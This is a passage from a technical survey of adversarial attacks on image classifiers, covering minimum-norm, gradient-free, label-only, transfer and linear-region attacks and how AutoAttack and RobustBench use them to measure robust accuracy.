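The radius starts at 1. On the toy classifier, where the gradient always points the same way, the radius first grows to 1.05 and then shrinks at every step. After 42 steps it is 0.128, which still causes an error, and the next step takes it to 0.122, which doesn't. From then on it moves back and forth across the boundary. Each pair of steps multiplies it by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so the radii that cause an error slowly approach the true minimum of 0.126.

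On a CIFAR-10 network without adversarial training, 100 DDN steps gave a mean distance of 0.150, and the Carlini–Wagner attack gave 0.154 after about 36,000 gradient computations. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, DDN took under 10 minutes and the Carlini–Wagner attack took over 35 hours. DDN's mean distance was also smaller, at 0.383 against 0.469, although it found no adversarial example for 0.4% of the pictures. With 300 steps, DDN succeeded on every picture and its mean distance fell to 0.375. The Carlini–Wagner attack found smaller changes than DDN only on MNIST, by about 4%.

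DDN's rescaling works poorly in other norms, particularly those that favor changing only a few values. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) therefore introduces the Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN), which projects the change only when it exceeds the radius. FMN also uses the logit difference instead of cross-entropy.

Until FMN first succeeds, it estimates the radius by treating the network as linear:

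ε = ‖δ‖ + (lead of the correct class) / (size of the lead's gradient)

For each norm, the gradient's size is measured in the same way as the linear classifier's weights were. On the toy classifier, the first ℓ2 estimate is 0.4/√10, which is already exact. After the first success, FMN shrinks the radius by a fraction γ whenever the current picture causes an error and increases it by γ whenever it doesn't. The fraction γ falls towards 0.0001 over the run, so the radius settles. *HO-FMN* (2024), a paper on tuning FMN's settings, presents a later version that starts with an unlimited radius so that the search can explore freely in its first steps.

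Pintor and colleagues compared FMN with four other attacks, giving each at least 1,000 queries (counting only forward passes). FMN's advantage was largest in ℓ1. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, its median ℓ1 distance was 3.04 and the best other attack's was 3.75. In ℓ2 the difference was small, 0.61 against 0.63, and in ℓ∞ the two best attacks tied at 0.032.

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues combined FMN's moving radius with Auto-PGD (APGD), the fixed-budget attack that halves its step size when progress stalls. The combined attack, APGD-min, takes its first radius from the linear estimate. It then shrinks the radius towards the smallest distance found so far after each success and expands it after each failure. The step size changes in proportion to the radius, because a step that suits a large radius would overshoot a small one. At APGD's usual checkpoints, APGD-min can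 halve the step size and return to the best adversarial example found so far, whereas APGD would return to the image with the highest loss.

In ℓ2 and ℓ∞, APGD-min makes no other changes to APGD. In ℓ1, it follows a version of APGD that changes only some of the pixel values at each step, uses no momentum, and projects exactly onto the set of images that satisfy both the radius and the pixel limits.

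The evidence for APGD-min is mostly indirect. Scionis and colleagues used a greedy algorithm to divide 4,000 queries per image among several minimum-norm attacks, based on results from 17 networks. The algorithm assigned APGD-min 3,200 queries in ℓ∞, 2,900 in ℓ1 and only 1,600 in ℓ2, where the other 2,400 went to ALMA and PDGD.

### Projecting onto the decision boundary

The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) uses the linear case more directly. It approximates the boundary with every other class by a flat surface, using the logits and gradients at the current image (Croce and Hein, 2019, *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*). It then picks the nearest of these surfaces and calculates the closest point on it that has valid pixel values.

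An earlier attack, DeepFool, repeats a similar projection until the classifier makes a mistake. It is fast, but it has no step that moves back towards the original picture, so it can cross the boundary much further away than necessary. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, Rony and colleagues measured a median ℓ2 distance of 0.96 with DeepFool and 0.59 with DDN.

FAB projects both the current picture and the original onto the flat surface and takes a weighted average of the two projections. The original's projection gets a weight of at most 10% on MNIST and CIFAR-10, because the approximation is less reliable far from the current picture. FAB then goes slightly past the surface to make an error more likely. If the classifier makes an error, FAB records the distance, moves 10% of the way back towards the original and continues. FAB finishes with a short search along the line between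 the best adversarial example and the original.

FAB has no step size to tune, and multiplying all the logits by a constant does not change its result. Croce and Hein tested this on a CIFAR-10 network whose developers had proposed a new training loss as a defence. At 8/255 in ℓ∞, PGD with cross-entropy left robust accuracy at 90.2%. After Croce and Hein divided the logits by a million, PGD lowered it to 12.9%, or to 2.5% with larger steps. Without this rescaling, FAB lowered it to 0.3%. PGD with a logit-difference loss would probably also have avoided much of this problem.

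FAB's main drawback is that it needs a gradient for every class, which takes a lot of time and memory with ImageNet's thousand classes. A targeted version considers only one other class per run, though any misclassification still counts as a success.

### Counting changed values

Gradient methods have particular trouble with ℓ0, the number of changed values. If an attack reduces the change to one value from 0.3 to 0.2, the count stays the same. The count drops only when the change reaches exactly zero, and then it drops by one. Its gradient is therefore zero wherever it exists, so it can't be used to choose which changes to remove. Trying every combination is also impractical, because there are about 2 × 10^28 ways to choose 10 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture.

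Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack runs their ℓ2 attack, permanently restores the pixels whose changes hardly affect the output, and repeats until the ℓ2 attack fails. The remaining set of changed pixels can be larger than the true minimum, because the attack may have restored a pixel early on that the smallest set needs. The attack also counts a pixel once even if all three of its colour values change, so its count is not directly comparable with a count of changed colour values.

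FMN takes an ordinary gradient step and then keeps only the largest changes, as many as the radius allows. PDPGD normally sets small changes to zero in its proximal step, but Scionis and colleagues replaced this rule with a smoother one to get sparser results.

The σ-zero attack replaces the count with a function that has a useful gradient:

Σ δ_i² / (δ_i² + σ)

where σ is a small positive number. Each unchanged value contributes 0, and each value with a large change contributes almost 1. With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.01 contributes 0.09, a change of 0.1 contributes 0.91 and a change of 0.5 contributes 0.996. The slope is steepest for changes of about 0.02 and nearly flat for large ones, so minimising the sum pushes small changes towards zero and mostly leaves large ones alone.

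σ-zero minimises this sum together with a logit-difference loss that disappears once the classifier is wrong. Gradient steps rarely make a change exactly zero, so after each step the attack also removes every change below a threshold. It raises the threshold after a success, to make the change sparser, and lowers it after a failure.

σ-zero was one of four attacks that Cinà and colleagues found to be consistently strongest in a comparison of 102. When Scionis and colleagues divided 4,000 queries among σ-zero, PDPGD and FMN, σ-zero received 3,200.

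The ℓ0 distance an attack finds can be far larger than the true minimum. On one adversarially trained MNIST network, FMN changed a median of 9 values when Pintor and colleagues tuned its settings separately for each picture, but 33 when they used the same settings for all. For another attack, which follows the decision boundary, the median rose from 8 to 152. On a different MNIST network, the boundary attack needed a median of 94 changes even with individual tuning, while FMN needed 5. Testing with only the boundary attack would have greatly overestimated that network's robustness.

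### When to fix the budget instead

Minimum-norm attacks save the most computation when the tester wants a full curve of accuracy against perturbation budget. Croce and Hein timed FAB and PGD on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with 100 restarts each. FAB took 12,093 seconds and covered every budget. PGD took 31,900 seconds for five budgets in ℓ∞ or ℓ2, or about 6,400 seconds per budget. PGD was about twice as fast for one budget, and the attacks took about the same time for two budgets. Testing budgets in increasing order would reduce FAB's advantage over PGD, because a picture that fails at one budget needs no test at a larger one.

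When testing at a single budget ε, a fixed-budget attack also uses its queries more efficiently. It can stop on an image as soon as it finds a change within ε that causes an error, whereas a minimum-norm attack usually keeps looking for a smaller change, which won't affect the result.

Whether minimum-norm or fixed-budget attacks find more errors depends on the norm and the network. On Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes, Croce and Hein averaged robust accuracy over three networks and five budgets. PGD, a fixed-budget attack, gave slightly lower robust accuracy than FAB, a minimum-norm attack, in ℓ∞ (26.9% against 27.8%) and ℓ2 (31.8% against 33.2%), but FAB gave lower accuracy than PGD in ℓ1 (38.1% against 40.6%). Scionis and colleagues found a different pattern when they compared a combination of minimum-norm attacks with AutoAttack, which relies mainly on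 fixed-budget attacks. At the standard ℓ2 budgets, their combination gave equal or lower robust accuracy on all 13 networks held back for the test, even with only 4,000 queries per picture. In ℓ∞ it did so on only 5 of the 13, with 12,000 queries per picture, although AutoAttack used fewer than 7,000. The average difference in ℓ∞ was 0.2 percentage points.

Pintor and colleagues also compared FMN with PGD on two ordinary ImageNet networks, and FMN did at least as well in all six cases. In ℓ∞, for example, FMN fooled one network on 55.2% of pictures and PGD fooled it on 51.0%. But the ℓ∞ budget was 0.0004, about a tenth of one colour step, so an ordinary image file could not store the altered pictures. These results are weak evidence of which attack is better at 4/255, a budget almost 40 times larger.

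When an accurate distance matters enough to justify the extra computation, it is better to run several attacks and keep the smallest distance found for each picture. Rony and colleagues did this on an adversarially trained MNIST network. At an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, robust accuracy was 93.1% under DeepFool, 73.0% under the Carlini–Wagner attack and 69.9% under DDN. Keeping the smallest distance for each picture lowered it to 67.3%, so the weaker attacks found some changes within the budget that DDN missed.

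Combining the results of several attacks helps less if they all rely on the same misleading gradients. On a few MNIST networks, FMN found slightly larger changes than the other attacks did. Pintor and colleagues suspect that noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images hindered its first steps.

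## Search without gradients

A white-box tester can compute gradients but still benefits from attacks that don't use them, because some defences make the gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. This is called gradient masking. It can make most of the attacks described so far fail together, so that the classifier looks robust. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from MNIST, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. A network trained with a defence called logit squeezing had 70.6% robust accuracy after one run of PGD and 5.0% after 10,000 restarts. One run of the paper's own attack, which uses no gradients, left it at 2.6%.

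Black-box attacks use only a model's outputs. Some use the logits and others only the predicted label. The last attack in the table uses the model's weights, so it isn't a black-box attack, but it doesn't follow the gradient of a loss either.

| Attack | What it needs | Cost per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | the logits | usually at most 10,000 queries |
| Boundary Attack | the label, and a misclassified picture to start from | about 1.2 million queries on one ImageNet network |
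| HopSkipJump | the same as Boundary Attack | fewer queries than Boundary Attack |
| Transfer | a substitute model | one query to the tested model, plus an attack on the substitute |
| Linear-region attack | all the weights of a ReLU network | up to a million queries or more |

### Square Attack

Square Attack is a random search within a fixed budget. In ℓ∞ it works as follows:

1. Divide the picture into vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, raise or lower all the red values by ε, choosing the direction at random, and do the same for green and blue.
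2. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour, choose a direction at random and set every value in the square to its original value plus or minus ε, clipped to the range from 0 to 1.
3. Run the classifier on the new picture. Keep the square if it reduces the correct class's lead over its closest rival, and otherwise undo it.
4. Stop if the classifier is wrong. If not, go back to step 2, with smaller squares as the search goes on.

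Each new square takes one query. Every value is always at the edge of its permitted range, as it is in the worst change to a linear classifier.

The tester chooses only the share of the picture that the first squares cover, which was 5% in the ℓ∞ tests on ImageNet. In a run of 10,000 iterations, the attack halves this share after iterations 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000. On a picture 224 pixels wide, the side of the square shrinks from 50 pixels to 35, 25, 18 and eventually 3. The large early squares play the same role as the large early steps of APGD.

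Square patches are well suited to attacking convolutional networks, whose first layer slides small square filters across the image. A filter's output can change most when the altered patch covers the whole filter. Among patches of 36 pixels, a 6 by 6 square fully covers a 3 by 3 filter in 16 positions, a 4 by 9 rectangle in 14 and a 3 by 12 rectangle in 10. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, for a given number of pixels, a shape as close to square as possible always covers the filter in the most positions.

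They also measured how much each choice helped on an ordinary ResNet-50, a common ImageNet network. Altering scattered pixels, each in its own random direction, took 401 queries on average. Grouping the pixels into squares reduced this to 153, and using one direction per colour within each square reduced it to 73. Starting from random noise instead of stripes raised the average from 73 to 91 and the median from 11 to 26.

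The convergence proof covers only the slower version with independent directions, and it leaves out the limits on the change to the image. With one direction per colour, a 2 by 2 square can never make progress along certain fine patterns, because its effects on neighbouring pixels cancel.

The main test used 1,000 ImageNet images, three ordinary networks and a limit of 10,000 queries. SignHunter is an earlier attack that also uses only the model's scores.

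| Network | Square Attack: failures | Square Attack: average queries | Square Attack: median queries | SignHunter: average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0.3% | 197 | 24 | 471 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 73 | 11 | 129 |
| VGG-16 | 0.0% | 31 | 1 | 95 |

The median of 1 for VGG-16 means the random stripes alone fooled it on at least half of the pictures. The averages leave out failed attacks. The budget of 0.05 was about three times the usual 4/255.

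All the pixels share an ℓ2 budget, so the ℓ2 version picks two square windows at random, removes the change in one and uses the freed budget in the other. At an ℓ2 budget of 5, it failed on 7.1% of pictures for Inception v3 and on less than 1% for the other two networks.

Adversarially trained networks are much harder to fool this way. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) ran black-box attacks on 5,000 ImageNet pictures at 4/255, against models from the RobustBench leaderboard. On an adversarially trained ResNet-50, Square Attack succeeded on 16.05% of pictures and AutoAttack, which includes Square Attack, on 43.84%. On Swin-L, one of the most robust models, they succeeded on 8.65% and 25.98%. Gradients are clearly worth using on these networks, and Square Attack is mainly useful for checking gradient attacks. If it finds errors that a long gradient attack missed, something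 is probably wrong with the gradients or with how the tester used them.

MNIST is an exception. With 50 restarts of 20,000 queries each, Square Attack reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues to 88.25% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, close to the best published white-box result of 88.13%. On another well-known network, it lowered the best published figure from 93.33% to 92.58%. But this took up to a million queries per image.

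### Attacks that see only the label

Square Attack still needs the logits to tell whether a square helped. When only the predicted label is available, there is no such signal until the label changes. Boundary Attack, introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017), therefore starts with an image that the classifier already gets wrong and moves it towards the original.

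The attack can start from random noise, redrawn until the classifier gives a wrong label. Each iteration takes a small random step sideways, keeping the same distance from the original picture, and then a small step towards the original. The attack keeps the new picture only if the label is still wrong. If the boundary between right and wrong labels is nearly flat at the scale of these steps, about half of the sideways steps should still give a wrong label, so the attack shortens them when far fewer do. It also shortens the steps towards the original when too many fail, and it has converged once the length of those steps approaches zero.

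On ResNet-50, Boundary Attack took 1.2 million forward passes per picture, averaged over 20 pictures. The Carlini–Wagner attack took 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes, and DeepFool took 7 forward and 37 backward passes. Boundary Attack's median ℓ2 distance was about a third smaller than Carlini–Wagner's (at its default settings) and about 15% larger than DeepFool's.

A change can become hard to see long before the attack converges. In one targeted example, the attack started from a photograph of a Dalmatian and moved towards one of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, the picture showed the cat with no visible trace of the dog, but the network still labelled it a Dalmatian.

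Defensive distillation enlarges a network's logits, but this doesn't hinder Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted labels. When Brendel and colleagues tested distilled networks, FGSM failed but Boundary Attack still found small adversarial changes. With distillation, the median distance rose by about 8% on MNIST and about 50% on CIFAR-10. They describe the distances as fairly similar with and without distillation, which is true on MNIST, but distillation may have helped a little on CIFAR-10.

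Boundary Attack learns very little from a rejected step. HopSkipJump, from Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, uses the rejected steps too. It first moves to the boundary, then repeats three operations:

1. Try many tiny random changes around the current picture. Average their directions, counting a direction as positive if the label is wrong and reversing it if the label is right.
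2. Move along this average direction, further into the misclassified side, with a step that the attack shortens if necessary.
3. Return to the boundary with a binary search along the line to the original picture.

The toy classifier with score 3a − b − 1 shows how the first operation works. At the boundary picture (0.5, 0.5), lowering a or raising b gives the wrong label, "frog", while raising a or lowering b gives "ship". Reversing the two changes that give "ship" and averaging all four gives the direction (−0.5, 0.5), which is about 27 degrees away from the best one, (−3, 1). Using many random directions reduces the error. For smooth classifiers, Chen and colleagues prove that the expected estimate approaches the direction of the true gradient as the test changes get smaller.

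HopSkipJump still estimates a gradient, but it needs only labels at the boundary to do so, so flat or badly scaled logits don't affect it. A very jagged boundary could still mislead it. Chen and colleagues report that HopSkipJump needs significantly fewer queries than Boundary Attack. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, reports that HopSkipJump also did better than Boundary Attack on defended MNIST networks with the same number of queries.

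Query counts matter even more to an outside attacker. Google's image-recognition service accepted 1,800 requests per minute at the time, so making 1.2 million queries for one picture would have taken about 11 hours. A white-box tester has no such limit, but running label-only attacks on thousands of pictures still takes a lot of computation.

### Transfer from a substitute model

Adversarial examples for one network often fool another network trained on the same task. A tester can therefore run a gradient attack on a substitute model and try the resulting picture on the model under test. This needs only one query to the tested model, and misleading gradients in that model don't affect the search. Most of the work is finding or training a suitable substitute.

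Attacks that use ordinary substitutes work well against ordinary networks but very badly against robust ones. Djilani and colleagues tested LGV, a transfer attack that collects variants of the substitute by training it further. With a perturbation limit of 4/255, it succeeded on 90.11% of images against an ordinary ResNet-50 and on 2.92% against an adversarially trained one.

Robust substitutes work better against robust networks. BASES, a partly query-based attack, combines several substitutes and adjusts the weight given to each according to the tested model's responses. Against the robust Swin-L, it succeeded on 1.26% of pictures with ordinary substitutes and on 12.55% after Djilani and colleagues added robust ones, which is more than Square Attack achieved on the same model. This test favoured BASES because one of the added substitutes was Swin-B, a smaller model of the same design from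 the same developers. Against an ordinary ResNet-50, robust substitutes reduced BASES's success rate from 81.08% to 17.94%.

One defended model that Djilani and colleagues tested combines a robust network with an ordinary one. It was among the best under AutoAttack, but several transfer attacks fooled it more often than they fooled older, much less robust networks. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ordinary network makes the model vulnerable, because most substitutes resemble that network.

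These results don't show that transfer attacks can replace white-box attacks on robust models, since even a 12.55% success rate is less than half of AutoAttack's 25.98%. A transfer attack could still lower measured robust accuracy if it fooled the model on images that AutoAttack missed, but its overall success rate doesn't show whether it does.

### Searching the linear regions

In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) look for the smallest ℓ2 change to an image that makes a ReLU network misclassify it. The network is linear within each region of inputs that activate the same ReLUs, and their attack searches these regions one at a time.

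Within one region, the nearest mistake is the solution to a convex problem: find the closest picture to the original where a rival's logit is at least as high as the correct one. The picture must have valid pixel values and stay inside the region, which adds one linear condition per ReLU. Solving this for every region would give the exact minimum, but there are far too many regions, so the attack samples them:

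1. Take a training picture from a likely wrong class and use a binary search to find where the line from it to the original crosses the boundary.
2. Solve the convex problem in the region around that point.
3. Sample a random point near the best adversarial example so far, usually on the side facing the original. If its region is new, solve the problem there too, and keep any closer mistake.

The attack checks 400 or 500 regions from each of several starting pictures.

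An earlier version could handle only fully connected networks with up to 10,000 neurons. It stored all the conditions as a matrix with one row per neuron and one column per pixel value. For the largest CIFAR-10 network in the new tests, with almost 2.9 million neurons, that matrix would take up about 35 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers. The new solver uses only products of the matrix with vectors, which it can compute with forward and backward passes through the network. It therefore never builds the matrix and needs little more memory than the network itself.

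The solver also keeps a lower bound on the distance to the nearest mistake in the region. When this bound exceeds the shortest distance found so far, the attack abandons the region. These changes and the move from CPUs to GPUs made the attack more than a thousand times faster.

The attack is still slow. On CIFAR-10, it uses three starting images, up to 400 regions per starting image and up to 500 solver iterations per region. That is up to 600,000 iterations for each image attacked, and each iteration needs at least one forward and one backward pass. Attacking 500 images took 150 hours on one GPU, compared with 55 hours for the Carlini–Wagner attack and 18 hours for PGD with 10,000 restarts at a single budget.

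The largest reductions were on an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained for ℓ∞ robustness. The table gives its robust accuracy on 500 images at three ℓ2 budgets.

| Attack | ε = 1.5 | ε = 2.0 | ε = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 93.2% | 91.8% | 90.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner, 100,000 iterations | 77.6% | 64.4% | 53.8% |
| PGD, 10,000 restarts | 74.8% | 53.6% | 24.8% |
| Linear-region attack | 25.8% | 3.2% | 0.4% |

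The attack also lowered the measured robust accuracy of MNIST networks trained to make robustness proofs easier. On one of these, robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 2.0 fell from 27.0% under PGD to 4.8%. The attack made much less difference on CIFAR-10. It was slightly weaker on average than the Carlini–Wagner attack in the main tests, and its biggest improvement over PGD on the largest network was 3 points, measured on only 100 images.

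In the main tests, the robust accuracy measured with the linear-region attack was never more than 5 percentage points above the lowest that any attack found. But the attack works only on networks built from piecewise linear parts. The largest network normalises each picture in a step that isn't linear, so Croce and colleagues had to replace that step.

Square Attack also exposed the weakness on MNIST, with far less computation. On an ℓ∞-trained network from Mądry and colleagues, one run of at most 10,000 queries lowered robust accuracy to 16.7% at an ℓ2 budget of 2.0 and to 2.4% at 2.5. PGD with 100 restarts had left robust accuracy at 59.8% and 36.0% at the same budgets.

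## A fixed set of attacks as the common test

Different attacks often fail on different images, so testers combine their results image by image. Suppose that, out of ten images, attack A finds adversarial examples for images 1 to 4 and attack B for images 3 to 6. Each attack alone leaves six images correctly classified, a robust accuracy of 60%. Together they break images 1 to 6, so robust accuracy falls to 40%. As with restarts, adding an attack can lower the combined robust accuracy but never raise it.

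Averaging the two results would still give 60%, even though the tester has adversarial examples for six of the ten images. Croce and colleagues list this kind of averaging among the faults of DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark.

Combining attacks helps more when they succeed on different images. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* reports results for four attacks, separately and together. On one CIFAR-10 network, the separate attacks left robust accuracy at 59.09%, 33.61%, 31.19% and 64.22%, and the combination left it at 29.35%. On another, the strongest single attack left 59.54% and all four together left 59.53%, a difference of one image in 10,000.

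### AutoAttack

Those four attacks make up AutoAttack, which has become the usual test for new defences. The standard version runs them in this order:

1. APGD with cross-entropy: one untargeted run of 100 iterations.
2. APGD with the targeted DLR loss: nine runs of 100 iterations, one per target class.
3. FAB, in its targeted version: nine runs of 100 iterations.
4. Square Attack: one run of 5,000 queries.

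The tester chooses only the norm and ε. All other settings are the same for every network and dataset. Square Attack keeps the schedule meant for 10,000 queries but runs fewer, so it stops before it reaches its smallest squares.

Once an attack breaks an image, the later attacks skip it. The order of the attacks therefore affects the running time but, apart from random variation, not the final robust accuracy. APGD comes first because it is fast and breaks most of the images that any of the four attacks can break. An image that no attack breaks goes through all four, so the most robust networks take the longest to test.

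The paper's introduction seems to describe an earlier version of AutoAttack, which had five restarts for each of the three gradient attacks and a variant called AutoAttack+ that needed slightly more computation. The experiments use the settings listed above. Both versions allow up to ten APGD runs per image, but the later one aims nine of them at particular classes. Targeting also helped FAB, which gave lower robust accuracy on 29 of 32 networks with nine targets than with five untargeted restarts. The experiments differ from today's standard version only in reporting each attack's result on the whole test set, including images that another attack had broken.

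The paper used a modified test for classifiers whose output can change between runs because they include a random step. In this test, APGD averages 20 gradients at each step, and Square Attack keeps a square only if it helps on average over 20 forward passes. The test omits FAB, whose adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness can undo them.

### The 2020 retest

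The AutoAttack paper retested more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. The 49 results mentioned earlier were for deterministic classifiers. All but one were lower than claimed, and the median drop across the 49 was 3.9 percentage points. The paper also retested nine randomised classifiers, which all did worse than claimed, seven of them by more than 10 points.

The retest also changed which defences looked best. Of 25 CIFAR-10 networks tested at 8/255 in ℓ∞, the one with the highest claimed robust accuracy fell from 68.7% to 36.45% and ranked 17th. The adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues, an older and simpler defence, fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%. The largest drop was on MNIST, where one network fell from 64.25% to 0%.

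Small drops are harder to interpret, because they could come from differences between the original tests and the retests that would not explain a drop of 30 points. Some of the original papers had used only part of the test set, and a few of the retested networks were new copies, trained with the developers' code because the originals were not available.

| Attack | Claims it lowered on its own (of 49) | Largest gap to the best single attack (main results) |
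|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 21 | 89 points |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 45 | under 12 points |
| FAB, targeted | 39 | 59 points |
| Square Attack | 17 | 70 points |

Targeted APGD was the most reliable of the four attacks, but it sometimes failed. One network used k-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps only the largest activations in each layer and makes the classifier's output jump as the image changes. FAB found no adversarial examples for this network, and targeted APGD left its accuracy at 32.34%. Square Attack, which doesn't need gradients, lowered it to 20.44%.

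Square Attack also did best on MNIST, where it lowered all nine claimed accuracies. For one MNIST network, a verifier had proved that worst-case accuracy was at least 93.32%. AutoAttack gave an upper bound of 93.96%, which is at most 0.64 points too high. The best gradient attack alone gave an upper bound of 94.88%.

### RobustBench's rules

Croce and colleagues built the RobustBench leaderboard around AutoAttack. Developers who want to enter a network must have a public paper describing the method and share the trained network with the maintainers, who run AutoAttack themselves. Developers who send only their own AutoAttack result get an entry marked "unverified", which the maintainers may later remove.

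RobustBench also restricts the kinds of classifier it accepts:

- **The gradients must not be zero in general.** A classifier that first rounds its input to a few levels has a zero gradient almost everywhere, which gives gradient attacks nothing to follow.
- **The output must not be random.** Randomness makes gradient estimates noisy and weakens standard attacks. It also complicates the definition of robust accuracy, since the same image can be right on one run and wrong on the next.
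- **The classifier must not run an optimisation loop.** Some defences search for a cleaned-up version of each picture before classifying it. Computing a gradient through that search is very difficult or extremely expensive.

Croce and colleagues argue that such defences, unless they have a proof, often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. They acknowledge that the rules may bias the leaderboard and plan to relax them if a reliable standard test for the excluded defences appears. For now, a high rank means only that a network did well among those that standard attacks can reliably test.

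Gradient masking can still occur in a network that follows the rules, so AutoAttack gives a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the three gradient attacks. The k-winners-take-all network prompted this rule. Its developers had claimed 52.4% robust accuracy, but AutoAttack measured 18.50%. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack 30 times instead of once, the figure fell another 11 points, to 7.40%. The network was the only entry flagged among more than 120 evaluations when Croce and colleagues described the benchmark.

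A separate column gives the lowest robust accuracy found by AutoAttack or any other evaluation. Some developers, for example, test their networks with AutoAttack and another targeted attack together, which sometimes gives a slightly lower figure.

### Fitting a defence to the test

One objection to a fixed public test is that developers know the four attacks and all their settings, so they can adjust a defence until those particular attacks fail. A developer who tries 50 variants and publishes the one with the best AutoAttack score has fitted the defence to the test to some extent, even if they acted in good faith.

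The benchmark uses AutoAttack as a minimum test. Croce and colleagues say they want the best known estimate of each network's robust accuracy, and they regard AutoAttack as complementary to adaptive attacks, which testers design for one particular defence. They invite outsiders to submit lower results, and they run further tests on flagged entries themselves. They have said they will replace AutoAttack if another standard attack consistently beats it with a similar amount of computation.

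This answer is only partly convincing, because it depends on outsiders doing the work. Croce and colleagues criticise an earlier site, RobustML, for relying on outside evaluations that did not arrive often enough. RobustBench improves on RobustML by running AutoAttack on every verified entry, but this does not help against a defence fitted to AutoAttack. The warning appears only when Square Attack succeeds where the gradient attacks failed, so a defence that hinders all four attacks equally would not trigger it. It therefore seems sensible to trust AutoAttack more for variants of adversarial training, which many researchers have attacked over the years, than for a new kind of defence that nobody else has examined.

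### The cost of a full test

Scionis and colleagues measured how many queries AutoAttack uses on 30 robust networks. The highest count was 7,566 queries per image, on a CIFAR-10 network with 77.1% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Testing that one network on all 10,000 test images would take about 76 million queries for a single norm and ε. On a network with 0% robust accuracy, AutoAttack used about 195 queries per image.

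The reported query counts lie close to a straight line, at about 200 queries per image plus 95 for each percentage point of robust accuracy. Testing a network with 50% robust accuracy therefore takes about 5,000 queries per image, or 50 million for the full test set.

In *Less is More?* (2025), Melis, Scionis and colleagues counted the queries used by each attack. Their counts imply that an image on which no attack succeeds takes about 200 queries in the first attack, 1,800 in the second, 2,700 in FAB and 5,000 in Square Attack, or about 9,700 in total. If the paper's running times are in seconds, a full ℓ∞ test of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on one GPU took between 9 and 101 minutes, depending on the network. At that rate, testing the slowest network on all 10,000 images would take about 17 hours.

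Testing fewer images is the simplest way to save time, but it adds sampling error. If robust accuracy is p and the tester picks n images at random, the 95% margin is approximately

±1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

| Images tested | Margin at 50% robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±13.9 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points |
| 5,000 | ±1.4 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 point |

A small sample can skew a robustness estimate, as RobustBench's example code shows. Croce and colleagues run a reduced version of AutoAttack, with two attacks on 50 images, and get a robust accuracy of 52%. The same network scores 59.53% in the full test. A weaker attack should give a higher figure, so the 50 images were probably harder than average.

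The margin of error for comparing two networks is smaller when both are tested on the same images. Suppose that, out of 1,000 images, 40 are robust only on network X and 20 only on network Y. X is 2 points ahead, with a margin of about ±1.5 points. With a different set of 1,000 images for each network, the margin would be about ±4.4 points for networks near 50% robust accuracy, which is too wide to tell which is better.

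None of these margins account for adversarial examples that the attacks missed, and testing more images doesn't correct for those.

### Leaving out attacks

The other way to save time is to run fewer attacks. Melis and colleagues tested this on four defended networks, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Three were adversarially trained, and the fourth used k-winners-take-all. The table gives the results for ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. "Two attacks" means the two versions of APGD.

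| Network | Images broken by two attacks | Images broken by all four | Queries per image, two attacks | Queries per image, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 32.2% | 32.2% | 1,440 | 6,683 |
| PreActResNet-18 | 41.4% | 41.4% | 1,260 | 5,792 |
| XCiT-L12 | 41.8% | 41.9% | 1,262 | 5,755 |
| ResNet-18 with k-winners-take-all | 75.6% | 86.5% | 629 | 1,818 |

On the three adversarially trained networks, stopping after APGD used about 78% fewer queries and missed at most one of the 1,000 images. In ℓ2, it used about 79% fewer and missed none. Even if FAB and Square Attack break no further images in a sample of 1,000, they could still break up to about 0.3% of images in general. The AutoAttack paper's results also suggest that these two attacks add little. On its ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, targeted APGD alone brought robust accuracy within 0.24 percentage points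 of the result from all four attacks.

For such networks, it seems better to use the saved queries to test more images. The full test of the WideResNet used 6.7 million queries on 1,000 images. With that many queries, a tester could have run both versions of APGD on about 4,600 images, which would have reduced the sampling margin from ±2.9 to about ±1.3 points.

On the k-winners-take-all network, the shorter test would have given a robust accuracy of 24.4% instead of 13.5%. Melis and colleagues therefore recommend the full set when a tester suspects that a defence interferes with gradients. But testers often suspect this only after running Square Attack. A reasonable compromise would be to run Square Attack on a random sample of the images that survive APGD. A sample of 200 would take at most a million queries and would easily reveal an overestimate as large as the one above.

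Melis and colleagues also switched off random starting points and gradient averaging, which is meant for randomised classifiers. On the adversarially trained networks, either change typically altered the result by 0.1 points or less.

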